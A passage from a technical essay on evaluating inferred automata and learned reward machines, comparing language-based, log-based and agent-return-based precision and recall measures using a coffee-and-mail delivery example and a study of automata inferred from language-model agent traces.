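Clun and colleagues leave open whether a model with fewer wrong traces always gets the better score. The equation for $\lambda$ shows that it doesn't. A trace contributes $\lambda^{-(|t|+1)}$ to the sum, so with $\lambda$ near 2.3 each additional event divides its influence by about 2.3. Compare a machine whose only mistake is rejecting *abd* with one that accepts every valid trace of up to 30 events and none that is longer. The second is wrong about infinitely many traces, yet its recall is 0.998, slightly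 above the first machine's 0.997. This order is defensible, since an agent that needs more than 30 events to fetch two items is rare and *abd* is one of the two shortest ways to do the job. But the evaluator didn't choose to emphasise short traces and can't see that emphasis from the score. *Regular Language Distance and Entropy*, which builds several distances between languages on entropy, also reports that only some of them behave well.

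The quotient is more informative when the evaluator also checks whether a score is exactly 1. Polyvyanyy and colleagues took two published software specifications, one for network sockets and one for part of a database library, and generated logs of increasing size from each. A process-mining algorithm inferred a model from every log. Precision against the specification was exactly 1 in every case, which proves that none of the inferred models over-generalised. They propose using the trend in recall to test the algorithm, because an algorithm given more correct traces should infer a model that covers more of the specification, and one whose recall falls is losing information.

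The approach also scales well. The eigenvalue computation needs only the matrix's nonzero entries, and it took about 81 minutes for an automaton with 105,387 states. The method is iterative, with no guaranteed number of steps, and its running time depends on the automaton's structure as well as its size.

All of these scores count a trace as shared only if both models accept it exactly, so a trace that differs in one event is as wrong as one that differs in all of them. *Entropia* (Polyvyanyy, García-Bañuelos and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that also offers a more lenient comparison. This comparison replaces each language with the set of its subtraces, the sequences left after deleting any number of events from a trace, and then computes the same quotients. A third option limits how many events may be deleted.

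This leniency makes sense for a business process in which someone forgot to record a step, but for the delivery machines it removes the distinction that matters. Deleting the *b* from *abd* gives *ad*, so the trace that skips the mail becomes a subtrace of a valid one. In both the intended machine and the strict one, any string of pick-ups, with or without a delivery at the end, is a subtrace of some longer valid trace. After the replacement, all three machines therefore have the same language, and the loose and strict machines both get a precision and a recall of 1. Even if only one deletion is allowed in the intended machine's traces, the loose machine's precision is 1.

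## Scoring against a log when the true automaton is unknown

The methods described so far compare an inferred model with a reference model. But people often infer an automaton because they have no reference model, only an event log of what a system did. Process miners have developed many scores that compare a model directly with a log. Most are also called precision and recall, but their meaning differs because the log replaces the reference model.

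The calculations in this section use a log of ten runs in which an agent earned the delivery reward: *abd* six times, *bad* three times and *aabd* once.

### What changes when the log is the reference

Syring, Tax and van der Aalst (2019), in *Evaluating Conformance Measures in Process Mining using Conformance Propositions*, define recall as the fraction of the observed behaviour that the model allows. Process miners often call this replay fitness. Precision is the fraction of the behaviour allowed by the model that appears in the log. If $T$ is the set of distinct traces in the log and $H$ the inferred model, the simplest versions are

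$$\text{fitness} = \frac{|T \cap L(H)|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{log precision} = \frac{|T \cap L(H)|}{|L(H)|}.$$

Log precision is undefined for a model whose loops let it accept infinitely many traces, so we again count only traces of at most five events. The intended machine accepts 22 of these, and the log contains three of them. Its log precision is therefore 3/22, or 0.14, although it makes no mistakes. The other 19 traces are valid, but they lower the score as errors would because the agent has not produced them yet. The loose machine gets 3/30, or 0.10. The strict machine accepts 11 traces, two of which are in the log, so it gets 2/11, or 0.18, which is higher than the intended machine's score even though the strict machine wrongly rejects *bad*.

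The log doesn't show whether an unrecorded trace is valid, so a better formula can't determine whether a model is wrong to accept it. Syring and colleagues point out that false positives can't be found without a model of the real process. They also cite an evaluation by Janssenswillen and Depaire, who concluded that no existing log-based measure reliably captures how similar a model is to the process behind the log. Log precision measures how far a model goes beyond the log, so a low value may mean that the model is too loose or that the log is too small.

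The prefix tree, which accepts exactly the recorded traces, scores 1 on both fitness and log precision. To avoid rewarding such memorisation, process miners use a third criterion, generalisation, which Syring and colleagues define as the probability that unseen runs will fit the model. But a high generalisation score doesn't rule out over-generalisation, since a model that accepts everything will fit any future run.

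### Replay fitness and alignments

The simplest way to account for repetitions is to count runs instead of distinct traces. The strict machine accepts seven of the ten runs, so its fitness is 0.7. Under this measure, a run with one unexpected event counts the same as a run in which nothing fits, and process miners usually prefer a measure that distinguishes the two.

An alignment matches a recorded trace with a trace that the model accepts, using three kinds of step. In a synchronous move, the log and the model have the same event. In a log move, an event occurs only in the log, and in a model move only in the model. Log moves and model moves usually cost 1 each and synchronous moves cost nothing, and the algorithm looks for the cheapest alignment. For *bad* and the strict machine, the cheapest one adds an *a* at the front:

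| Log | – | *b* | *a* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict machine | *a* | *b* | *a* | *d* |

The cost is 1. To turn costs into a score, the method divides the total cost of the log by the cost of the worst case, in which the log and the model never move together:

$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{total cost}}{\text{events in the log} + \text{runs} \times \text{length of the shortest accepted trace}}.$$

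The three runs of *bad* have a total cost of 3. The log has 31 events in ten runs, and the shortest trace that the strict machine accepts has three events, so the fitness is $1 - 3/(31 + 30) = 0.95$. This figure is sensible for an office procedure in which someone forgot to record a step, but misleading for a reward machine. An agent that delivers both items in the wrong order gets no reward, and this happens in 30% of the recorded runs.

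Older methods replay the log on a Petri net, a diagram in which events move tokens between places. Token replay counts the tokens produced ($p$), consumed ($c$), added because they were missing ($m$) and left over at the end ($r$). The score is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - m/c) + \frac{1}{2}(1 - r/p)$. If several transitions have the same label, the counts depend on which of them the replay uses, so the same log and model can get different scores.

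### Four ways to measure log precision

**Escaping edges.** This method avoids infinite languages by looking only at the points that recorded runs have reached. For every prefix in the log, it compares the events the model allows next with the events that followed in the log. An event that the model allows but that never followed is an escaping edge. Precision is the share of allowed edges that do not escape, where each prefix counts as often as runs have reached it:

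$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_s v(s)\, o(s)}{\sum_s v(s)\, e(s)}.$$

Here $v(s)$ is the number of runs that reach the prefix $s$, $o(s)$ is the number of different events that followed it, and $e(s)$ is the number of events the model allows after it. For the intended machine, we count an event as allowed if the agent can still earn the reward afterwards:

| Prefix | Runs | Followed in the log | Allowed by the intended machine | Escaping |
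|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 10 | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | none |
| *a* | 7 | *a*, *b* | *a*, *b* | none |
| *aa* | 1 | *b* | *a*, *b* | *a* |
| *b* | 3 | *a* | *a*, *b* | *b* |
| *ab* | 6 | *d* | *a*, *b*, *d* | *a*, *b* |
| *ba* | 3 | *d* | *a*, *b*, *d* | *a*, *b* |
| *aab* | 1 | *d* | *a*, *b*, *d* | *a*, *b* |

The weighted sums are 48 and 72, so precision is 0.67. Every escaping edge is a correct continuation that the agent never tried. The loose machine also allows *d* after *a*, *aa* and *b*, which raises the denominator to 83 and lowers precision to 0.58. The strict machine can't replay *bad*, so the method first replaces it with its aligned version, *abad*. This gives 53/71, or 0.75, so the strict machine again scores higher than the correct one.

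Goedertier and colleagues add artificial counterexamples, called negative events, to the log. If an event never follows a given sequence in the log, their method treats it as impossible there and counts a model that allows it as imprecise. In our log, only *d* follows *ab*, so the method would rule out a further pick-up at that point, although the intended machine allows one. A later version weights each negative event according to the length of the longest matching sequence in the log.

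**Anti-alignments.** An anti-alignment is a trace that the model accepts and that is as far as possible from every trace in the log. Finding one is an alternative to counting the unrecorded traces. The method of van Dongen, Carmona and Chatain removes one trace from the log, finds an anti-alignment of the remaining log that is no longer than the removed trace, and measures the distance between the two traces. If the model accepts only the recorded traces, the anti-alignment is the removed trace itself, so the distance is 0.

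Suppose we remove *abd* from the log and measure distance by the number of insertions and deletions needed to turn one trace into another. Among traces of up to three events, the intended machine accepts only *abd* and *bad*. Since *bad* is still in the log, the anti-alignment is *abd*, at distance 0 from the removed trace. For the loose machine, the anti-alignment is *bbd*, which is two edits from *bad* and three from *aabd*. It is also two edits from the removed trace, so the loose machine loses precision. The method also looks for an anti-alignment much longer than any recorded trace. The intended machine scores badly on this too, since it accepts a hundred *b*'s followed by *ad*. Unlike the other methods, this one produces a specific trace to check. For *bbd*, an engineer can ask whether two mails and no coffee should earn the reward.

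**The entropy quotient.** The eigenvalue quotient from the previous section also works with the log as the reference. *Entropia*, a tool by Polyvyanyy and colleagues, treats the log as the "relevant" behaviour and the model as the "retrieved" behaviour, terms from search-engine evaluation. The three recorded traces have an eigenvalue of 1.291 and the intended machine has 2.294, so its precision is 0.56. The loose machine's precision is 0.55. For the strict machine, the numerator includes only *abd* and *aabd*, and precision is 0.54.

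The table adds the prefix tree and the perfect merge from the section on state merging.

| Machine | Runs accepted | Alignment fitness | Escaping-edge precision | Entropy precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect merge | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Intended | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Loose | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Strict | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Both precision measures favour machines that stay close to the log. They rank the intended machine above the loose one only because the loose machine accepts more traces, regardless of whether those traces are valid. The perfect merge scores far better than the intended machine even though it rejects most valid traces. The entropy quotient also ignores how often each trace occurs, so a single corrupted run changes the reference as much as a thousand correct runs of the same trace.

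*Entropia* also includes entropic relevance, a measure that uses frequencies. It is the average number of bits needed to encode a trace from the log using the model's probabilities, so lower is better. If every event that can still lead to a reward is equally likely, the average is 3.7 bits per run for the intended machine and 4.3 for the loose machine. It is only 1.8 for the perfect merge, so models that stay close to the log still score better even when the measure uses frequencies.

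### Which properties a sound measure should have

Log-based scores cannot be checked against the true automaton, so Syring and colleagues ask instead whether the scores behave consistently. They use 21 propositions that van der Aalst proposed a year earlier, and mark some as widely accepted and others as debatable. Under the two that apply to all measures, a score should be deterministic, and two models with the same language should get the same score. Five others concern recall, six precision and eight generalisation.

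The recall propositions require that a model's score never falls when the model accepts more traces or the log gains fitting traces, and that it is 1 if the whole log fits. They also include two debatable requirements, that recall stays the same when the entire log is repeated and that adding a non-fitting trace never raises it. For precision, removing unrecorded behaviour from the model or adding fitting traces to the log should never lower the score, and the score should be 1 if the model accepts exactly the recorded traces. The debatable precision requirements are that the score stays the same when non-fitting traces are added or the entire log is repeated, and that it is 1 whenever the log contains everything the model accepts.

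| Measure | Propositions it can violate |
|---|---|
| Recall: alignments | a non-fitting trace never raises the score |
| Recall: token replay | deterministic; same language, same score; a more permissive model never scores lower; a non-fitting trace never raises the score |
| Recall: entropy quotient | none |
| Precision: counting distinct traces | deterministic (undefined for models with loops) |
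| Precision: escaping edges, using all optimal alignments | every one except determinism and indifference to repeated logs |
| Precision: negative events | deterministic; same language, same score; removing unrecorded behaviour never lowers the score; fitting traces never lower it; non-fitting traces never change it |
| Precision: anti-alignments | fitting traces never lower the score; non-fitting traces never change it |
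| Precision: entropy quotient | none |

Some of these violations are easy to reproduce. On a log that contains only *bad*, the strict machine has an alignment fitness of $1 - 1/6 = 0.83$. Adding *baaaabd*, which the machine also rejects and which also needs only one extra *a* at the front, brings the total cost to 2 and the worst case to $10 + 6 = 16$. Fitness rises to 0.88 although no run in the log fits. In an example by Syring and colleagues, adding a non-fitting trace raises alignment fitness from 0.25 to about 0.63. They regard the violated proposition as debatable, because anyone who wants partial credit for nearly fitting traces has to accept such cases.

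A precision measure is harder to defend if it falls when the log contains more evidence for the model. Suppose the agent does an eleventh run, *aabababababd*, which is long but valid. It passes through eight new prefixes, and at each of them the intended machine allows three events but the log contains only one. The escaping-edge precision of the intended machine therefore falls from 0.67 to 0.61.

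The entropy quotient satisfies every recall and precision proposition, so it is reasonable to use it to track how scores change as a log or model changes. But the propositions place few constraints on the size of the differences. On our log, the intended machine scores only 0.016 higher than the loose one. The propositions also assume that the log is the standard. Any measure that never gives a lower score for removing unrecorded behaviour will favour the perfect merge over the intended machine, whatever the true process is.

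### Estimating what the log has missed

Generalisation depends on runs that nobody has recorded, so a measure has to infer their behaviour from the runs in the log. Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen did this by looking at how often runs visit each state of a model. If runs have visited a state $w$ times and only $n$ different events have followed, with $n$ much smaller than $w$, another visit will probably bring no new event. Their formula estimates the probability of a new event as

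$$\frac{n(n+1)}{w(w-1)} \quad \text{if } w \geq n+2, \text{ and 1 otherwise.}$$

The generalisation score is 1 minus the average of this probability over all events in the log. In the intended machine, for example, all ten runs pass through "both" and continue with *d*, so the estimate there is 2/90. The state "mail" has only three visits, all followed by *a*, so its estimate is 1/3.

On our log, the prefix tree scores 0.80, because it splits the runs among many rarely visited states. The intended machine and the perfect merge both score 0.91, although the perfect merge rejects most valid traces. The loose and strict machines are both wrong, yet they get the highest score, 0.96. The loose one scores well because it has few states, and the strict one because the method first aligns *bad* to a trace that the machine accepts.

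Syring and colleagues found similar problems with all three generalisation measures they examined. Each score can fall when the model accepts more traces or the log gains a fitting trace, and rise when the log gains a non-fitting trace.

**Held-out traces.** Another approach is to infer the model from part of the log and replay the rest. If the held-out runs come from the same source as future runs, the share the model accepts is an unbiased estimate of the share of future runs it will accept. Cross-validation repeats this with several splits. Syring and colleagues object that it evaluates the discovery algorithm and not a given model. That is true of the average score, but each model's score on runs it has not seen is still evidence about that model. The more serious limitation is that a log usually contains only valid runs, which never reveal over-generalisation.

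**Unseen species.** Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, that estimates the probability that the next observation is of a new species as $f_1/N$, where $f_1$ is the number of species seen exactly once and $N$ is the number of observations. If we treat each distinct trace as a species, only *aabd* occurs exactly once among the 10 traces in our log, so the estimated probability that the next run is a new trace, and that the prefix tree will reject it, is 1/10.

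The number of missing species is harder to estimate. The bias-corrected form of Anne Chao's estimator is $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$, where $f_2$ is the number of species that appeared exactly twice. On our log it gives 0, even though infinitely many valid traces are missing. Chao derived the estimator as a lower bound, and a log with a few frequent traces contains little information about rare ones.

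Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos (2022), in *Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered from Event Data*, generate new logs from the recorded one and score the model against them. The ordinary bootstrap draws traces from the log with replacement, so it never produces a new one. They therefore also recombine traces. If two traces share a sequence of *k* events, a new trace can follow one of them up to that point and the other afterwards. They show that, under standard assumptions in process mining, the estimate approaches the right value as the log gets better.

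The choice of *k* matters here for the same reason as in k-tails. With *k* = 1, the traces *abd* and *bad* share the event *a*, and crossing them there gives *babd*, which is valid, and *ad*, which is not. A model that correctly rejects *ad* then loses points. With *k* = 2, only *abd* and *aabd* share a pair of consecutive events, and crossing them gives no new traces.

**When to stop collecting traces.** Busany and Maoz (2016), in *Behavioral Log Analysis with Statistical Guarantees*, analyse a sample of a log's traces and bound the risk that the result differs from what the complete log would give. They apply this method to k-tails, among other algorithms. The reasoning is similar to that of the agreement test in the section on test traces. If 300 randomly chosen new traces add nothing to a model fixed beforehand, one can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of further traces would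 add something.

Such a guarantee concerns what the algorithm outputs, not whether that model is correct. Suppose k-tails with *k* = 1 is given enough delivery runs that every possible continuation appears after every prefix. While the agent lacks an item, the next event can be *a* or *b*, so the algorithm merges "start", "coffee" and "mail" into one state. The resulting automaton accepts any non-empty string of pick-ups followed by *d*, which is the language of the loose machine. More traces will not change it. With *k* = 2, the four working states of the intended machine have different continuations, so the same amount of data gives the correct language. Both results would pass a sufficiency test.

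### Automata inferred from the runs of language-model agents

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho et al., 2026) uses several of these measures. It infers automata from twelve public datasets of agent runs, including software repair, web browsing, customer service and desktop tasks. The traces record actions such as "search" or "edit", and most datasets mix successful and failed runs.

Their algorithm builds the prefix tree and merges all states that the same event leads to, so the state of the automaton is the last event. It then drops any transition that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state. The number of states is always the number of event types plus one. The datasets have between 6 and 42 event types, so the automata have between 7 and 43 states. Their small size is a consequence of the method, not a finding about how agents behave.

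On our ten delivery runs, this method makes both kinds of error. The event *a* comes directly before *d* in *bad*, and *b* comes directly before *d* in *abd*, so the automaton accepts *ad* and *bd*. The pair *aa* occurs only once, so the algorithm drops that transition and the automaton rejects *aabd*, a recorded success.

Cho and colleagues measure replay fitness as the share of a trace's events that the automaton can process, averaged over all traces. Fitness was at least 0.997 on held-out traces from every dataset. This is good evidence against under-generalisation, because most of the held-out traces are sequences that never occur in the training data. But a single-state automaton that accepts everything scored 1.000 on the same data.

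Replay fitness also doesn't measure whether a run succeeded, because every state is accepting and a run that stops halfway can still replay perfectly. When Cho and colleagues tried to use fitness alone to tell failed runs from successful ones, they did about as well as guessing. On software repair, the automaton built from successful runs has 16 transitions, and the overlap they report implies that 13 of these also occur in failed runs. They suggest that failing agents tend to cycle through familiar states.

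#### What rejecting random traces shows

Cho and colleagues use "precision" to mean specificity, as noted in the first section. Their automata reject every random trace and at least 99.9% of shuffled real traces. They claim this for eight datasets of real traces in the main text, but their detailed results list only six, plus one synthetic dataset.

Random traces are easy to reject, because a single forbidden step is enough. If an automaton allowed half of all events in every state, a random trace of twenty events would pass about once in a million attempts. Even a bad reward machine can reject nearly all random traces. For example, an automaton that accepts any string of pick-ups, with or without a delivery at the end, wrongly rewards an agent for delivering only the coffee. But a random string of twenty events over *a*, *b* and *d* passes only if none of the first nineteen events is *d*,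 which has probability $(2/3)^{19}$, so the automaton rejects 99.95% of these traces.

A harder test uses real traces with a small change, and Cho and colleagues report one in their appendix. Each cell gives the range over seven datasets:

| Change to a real trace | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring events | 93–100% |
| Insert an event | 90–100% |
| Replace an event | 77–100% |
| Shuffle the last 30% of the trace | 68–100% |
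| Delete an event | 61–98% |

The automaton checks only pairs of neighbouring events, which explains much of this pattern. Swapping two events in the middle of a trace creates three new pairs, inserting or replacing one creates two, and deleting one creates a single new pair. Deleting the last event creates none, so the automaton always accepts the result. The lowest rejection rate is 61%, for deletions in the telephone-support dataset.

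Missing steps matter a great deal if an automaton is to judge whether an agent did its job. The automaton inferred from our log accepts all three traces made by deleting one event from *abd*, including *ad*, which lacks the mail. But the 61% doesn't measure correctness either, because some steps in a support conversation are optional and a trace without them may be valid. Someone would have to label the accepted traces to find out how many are errors.

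The rejection rates are also not comparable with the precision of the process-mining algorithms in the same study, which ranges from 0.00 to 0.80. Precision here comes from conformance checking, which compares what a model allows with what the log contains. The intended delivery machine scores 0.67 on one such measure, although it would reject nearly all random strings.

#### What the convergence bound guarantees

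Cho and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges. Suppose that the traces are independent and come from a fixed distribution, and that each of the $r$ transitions in the automaton for that distribution appears in a trace with probability at least $p_{\min}$. The inferred automaton then equals that automaton with probability at least $1 - \delta$ after

$$N \geq \frac{1}{p_{\min}} \ln \frac{r}{\delta}$$

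traces. The proof adds up the probabilities of missing each transition. For the software-repair dataset, $r = 51$, $p_{\min} \approx 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ give 693 traces.

The proof leaves out the last step of the algorithm, which can drop a transition that has occurred only once. If each transition must appear in at least two traces, the same calculation gives about 920 traces. The correction is small, since the training set has 1,600.

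More importantly, the convergence is to the directly-follows automaton, which records which events can immediately follow which others, and not to the process that generated the traces. Cho and colleagues state this limitation and cite Gold's theorem as the reason. They also note that a trace can pass if it keeps the usual pairs of neighbouring events, whatever its overall order.

In the delivery example, the directly-follows automaton has eight transitions if the agent sometimes picks up the same item twice, with two from the start and three each after *a* and *b*. If each occurs in at least 10% of successful runs, the bound gives 51 runs for 95% confidence that the log contains all eight. Once it does, the automaton accepts exactly the same complete deliveries as the loose machine. Even an arbitrarily large log of successful runs won't let this method infer that a delivery needs both items,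 because the last event doesn't determine what the agent has collected.

Cho and colleagues mainly use their automata for prediction, and the evidence for that use is stronger. They predicted which runs would fail from the frequency of each transition, together with data such as error rates in each state. On held-out runs, the probability that their classifier rated a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the dataset, where 0.5 is chance. An automaton can therefore be a useful summary of what agents do even if its language is a poor test of whether they did it correctly.

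## Scoring a learned reward machine on the traces an agent can produce

The scores described so far use traces chosen by an evaluator or taken from a log. An agent that trains on a reward machine produces its own traces and favours those with the highest reward, so a learned machine can score well on test traces and still teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Many reward machines also give rewards at several points in a run, so a comparison needs to cover the reward at each step as well as whether the machine accepts the whole trace.

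### Overpaid and underpaid steps

*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines a learned machine as consistent with a recorded run only if the machine reproduces every reward in that run.

We can find where two machines differ by running both on the same labels. Let $r_i$ be the reward that the intended machine gives at step $i$, and $h_i$ the reward that the learned machine gives. The step is over-rewarded if $h_i > r_i$ and under-rewarded if $h_i < r_i$. These terms are not standard, but they extend false positives and false negatives to machines with several rewards. In the delivery example, the loose machine over-rewards the last step of *ad*, and the strict machine under-rewards the last step of *bad*.

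If no reward is negative, precision and recall can count reward instead of traces:

$$\text{precision}_w = \frac{\sum_t w(t) \sum_i \min(h_i, r_i)}{\sum_t w(t) \sum_i h_i}, \qquad \text{recall}_w = \frac{\sum_t w(t) \sum_i \min(h_i, r_i)}{\sum_t w(t) \sum_i r_i}.$$

The outer sums run over complete episodes $t$. If the only reward is a 1 at the end, these are the formulas from the first section. With penalties, positive and negative terms can cancel, so reporting the average excess reward and the average reward shortfall per run is clearer.

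Suppose the delivery task also gives a reward of 0.2 the first time the agent picks up each item, and a learned machine gives 0.2 at every pick-up but rewards deliveries correctly. On *aabd*, the intended machine gives 1.4 in total and the learned machine 1.6, because it also rewards the second *a*. Precision on this trace is 0.875 and recall is 1, but these scores don't show how the extra reward affects training. Agents usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward after $T$ steps by $\gamma^T$. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and each event takes one step, the trace *abd* is worth 1.07, while picking up coffee forever is worth 1.8, so an agent that trains on the learned machine never delivers anything. Excess reward is especially dangerous on a loop, because the agent can collect it repeatedly.

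Penalties can reveal an error earlier than acceptance alone. If reaching a dead end gives a reward of −1, as in Parac and colleagues' machines, the strict machine outputs −1 as soon as the agent picks up the mail first, where the intended machine outputs 0. The rewards therefore differ after one event, whereas acceptance differs only at the end of *bad*.

A learned reward machine can give the wrong reward on some steps without changing what the agent does. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, call two machines policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies choose the same actions with the same probabilities after every label history that can occur there. Machines that give the same reward sequences are always policy-equivalent, but policy-equivalent machines can give different rewards. For example, suppose each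 machine state $u$ has a number $\Phi(u)$, with 0 for the initial state and all final states, and we add $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to the reward for moving from $u$ to $u'$. The discounted additions cancel over a complete run, so its return is unchanged. The new machine may give too much reward for each first pick-up and too little for the delivery, but the agent has no reason to act differently. Comparing rewards step by step shows where two machines differ, but the agent's return is needed to tell whether the difference matters.

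### Transitions that the learned machine lacks

An automaton inferred from traces often has no transition from a state for an event that never occurred there. The earlier sections treated a missing transition as a rejection. A reward machine has to output something at every step of the agent's run, so the evaluator must decide what the machine does at a missing transition before scoring it.

Papers treat missing transitions in different ways. In Xu and colleagues' diagram of a driving task, a missing arrow means that the machine stays in its state and gives a reward of 0. Their fast learning algorithm, an adaptation of RPNI, instead sends every missing transition to a sink state, "where the output is fixed but arbitrary". In *Learning Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) draw an "otherwise" arrow that the machine follows when no other arrow applies. Shehab and colleagues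 require their solver to choose a next state for every label in every state, so the solver also chooses the transitions that the data don't cover.

The treatment of missing transitions can matter more than the learning algorithm. The perfect merge from the section on state merging has no transition for a further pick-up once the agent has both items. If a missing transition means rejection, its recall is 4/22 on traces of up to five events. If it means staying in the same state with reward 0, the machine remains in "ready" after any further pick-up and in the state for mail after a second *b*. It then rewards all 22 valid traces and no invalid ones, so its recall is 1.

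Staying in the same state is the right guess for events that change nothing, but not for events that spoil the task. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu et al., 2022) uses a task in which an agent must bring coffee to an office without crossing an obstacle, and a run may continue after the agent has crossed one. A machine inferred only from successful runs has no transition for obstacles. Under the "stay" convention, it remains in the same state when the agent crosses an obstacle, so it gives too much reward for every delivery that follows. The sink convention avoids this error if the fixed output is 0. If the output is 1, the agent can earn reward by doing something that never happened in the training data.

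### Feasible traces

The completed perfect merge still differs from the intended machine on the sequence *dabd*. It stays in the start state on the first *d* and then rewards the delivery, while the intended machine has already moved to "fail". This error has no consequences, because the episode ends at the first *d*, so no agent can produce *dabd*.

Xu and colleagues call a run attainable if each of its steps has a probability above zero in the environment, and a label sequence attainable, or feasible, if some attainable run produces it. Several reward machines can describe the same task and differ only on sequences that the environment does not permit. In their driving experiment, a car has to stop at intersections on ordinary roads but not on priority roads. The last machine inferred in a typical run of the algorithm was not the true one, but they report that the two agree on every attainable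 sequence.

To apply the restriction to precision and recall, we intersect both languages with the set $F$ of feasible traces:

$$\text{precision}_{w,F} = \frac{\sum_{t \in L(R) \cap L(H) \cap F} w(t)}{\sum_{t \in L(H) \cap F} w(t)}, \qquad \text{recall}_{w,F} = \frac{\sum_{t \in L(R) \cap L(H) \cap F} w(t)}{\sum_{t \in L(R) \cap F} w(t)}.$$

The environment defines an automaton for $F$. Its states are the situations the agent can be in, its arrows are the labelled moves with positive probability, and every state is accepting. Two routes can produce the same labels, so this automaton is usually nondeterministic. Counting each trace once requires a deterministic version, which, as Xu and colleagues note, can have up to $2^{|S|}$ states for an environment with $|S|$ situations.

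Scoring only feasible traces can remove every error from the score. Suppose the start, the coffee machine, the mail room and the office lie in that order along a corridor, and waiting in a room counts as another pick-up. The agent must pass the coffee machine first and the mail room last before it reaches the office, so every feasible delivery has the form *a*, any pick-ups, *b*, *d*. Seven such traces have at most five events, and the intended, loose and strict machines reward all seven. The loose machine accepts 30 traces up to this length, but 23 are infeasible, including all eight that it accepts wrongly. All 11 valid traces that the strict machine rejects are also infeasible. Both faulty machines therefore have a precision and a recall of 1 in this corridor.

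If a new door leads from the coffee machine straight to the office, *ad* becomes feasible and the loose machine gives it too much reward. A feasible-trace score therefore applies to one reward machine in one environment. Before using a reward machine in another building, it makes sense to also check the unrestricted score or to recompute the restricted one.

Feasibility is harder to define when the labels come from unreliable sensors. Verginis and colleagues describe a small grid in which a sensor reports an obstacle in an empty cell. One route from the coffee machine to the office passes through this cell, and another of the same length passes through a real obstacle. Both produce the labels "coffee", nothing, "obstacle", "office", but only the route through the empty cell earns the reward. No reward machine can assign the correct reward to both routes, because it receives the same input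 for each. In such cases, an evaluator has to compare rewards run by run, because the same label sequence can have different correct rewards.

### The agent chooses which feasible traces occur

Even a score restricted to feasible traces depends on how the evaluator weights them, and training changes the weights. Let $w(t)$ be the probability of a trace in the test and $\pi(t)$ its probability when the trained agent acts. The agent's share of wrongly paid traces satisfies

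$$\text{error}_\pi \leq \text{error}_w \cdot \max_t \frac{\pi(t)}{w(t)},$$

where the maximum runs over the wrongly paid traces. The ratio on the right has no upper limit, because an agent can concentrate on a trace that the test almost never produces. For example, in the section on test traces, one random walk on the loose machine produced wrong traces only 0.2% of the time. The trace *ad* has probability 0.0005 in that walk. An agent that always produces *ad* makes the ratio 2,000 and the bound 4, which says nothing about a share that cannot exceed 1.

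The table compares the weightings from the earlier sections with the behaviour of an agent that has learned to maximise its discounted reward. The values in the last row are derived below.

| Weighting | Precision of the loose machine | Recall of the strict machine |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, equal chances at each step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All traces of up to 5 events | 22/30 = 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Eigenvalue (entropy) quotient | 0.97 | 0.95 |
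| Limit of long traces | 1 | 0.50 |
| Optimal discounting agent | 0 | 0 or 1, depending on the map |

For precision, the agent in the last row trains on the learned machine, to check whether its rewarded traces are correct. For recall, it trains on the intended machine, to check whether the learned machine would reward the traces it produces.

If the only reward is a 1 at the end, a discounting agent takes the quickest route that the machine rewards. If each event takes equally long, the quickest rewarded traces are *ad* and *bd*. Both are wrong, so the loose machine's precision is 0. It is higher only if the other item lies on the way, as in the corridor. Without discounting, all rewarded routes are worth the same, and the precision depends on how the agent breaks ties.

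On a map, the times differ. Suppose the agent moves one cell per step on a grid, from the start at (0, 0). The mail room is at (2, 0), the coffee machine at (1, 4) and the office at (3, 3). The quickest way to produce *bd* takes 6 steps, *ad* takes 8, *bad* takes 10 and *abd* takes 14. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an optimal agent behaves as follows:

| Machine the agent trains on | Trace it learns | Steps | Return promised by that machine | Return under the intended machine |
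|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | *bad* | 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Loose | *bd* | 6 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Strict | *abd* | 14 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The loose machine predicts the highest return, but an agent trained on it earns the lowest true return, so a rising training curve is not evidence that the machine is right. Precision also falls towards 0 during training, because the agent at first moves almost at random and often collects both items by chance, but makes a smaller share of correct deliveries as it improves. An evaluator who estimates precision only from early runs will miss this drop.

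### What low recall costs

The strict machine has a recall of 0.5 by most of these measures, but its effect on the best return depends on the map. On the grid above, mail-first takes 10 steps and coffee-first takes 14. The strict machine forces the agent to take the longer route, which lowers the best return by about a third, from 0.35 to 0.23. If the coffee machine and the mail room swap places, coffee-first becomes the quicker route. An agent that trains on the intended machine would choose it anyway, so the strict machine doesn't lower the best return.

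Under-generalisation is harmless if the machine still rewards the best valid route. A machine that accepts only *abd* has a recall of 1/22 on traces of up to five events, but an agent trained on it behaves optimally on the swapped map. A machine that rejects only the best route can have a recall close to 1 and still lower the return. Rewarding the best route is enough when the agent can follow its plan exactly, but if the agent sometimes slips or a door may be closed, the machine must also reward valid alternatives.

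The two kinds of error also differ in how easily an agent discovers them. Xu and colleagues let the agent learn a policy and a reward machine at the same time. After each episode, their algorithm compares the rewards the agent received with those of the current machine. If they differ, it stores the episode as a counterexample and later infers a new machine. An agent that starts with the loose machine tries *bd* because the machine rewards it, and discovers the error when the environment gives no reward. An agent that starts with the strict machine keeps producing *abd*, for which the machine and the environment give the same reward. It discovers the error only if, while exploring, it happens to fetch the mail first and then complete the delivery.

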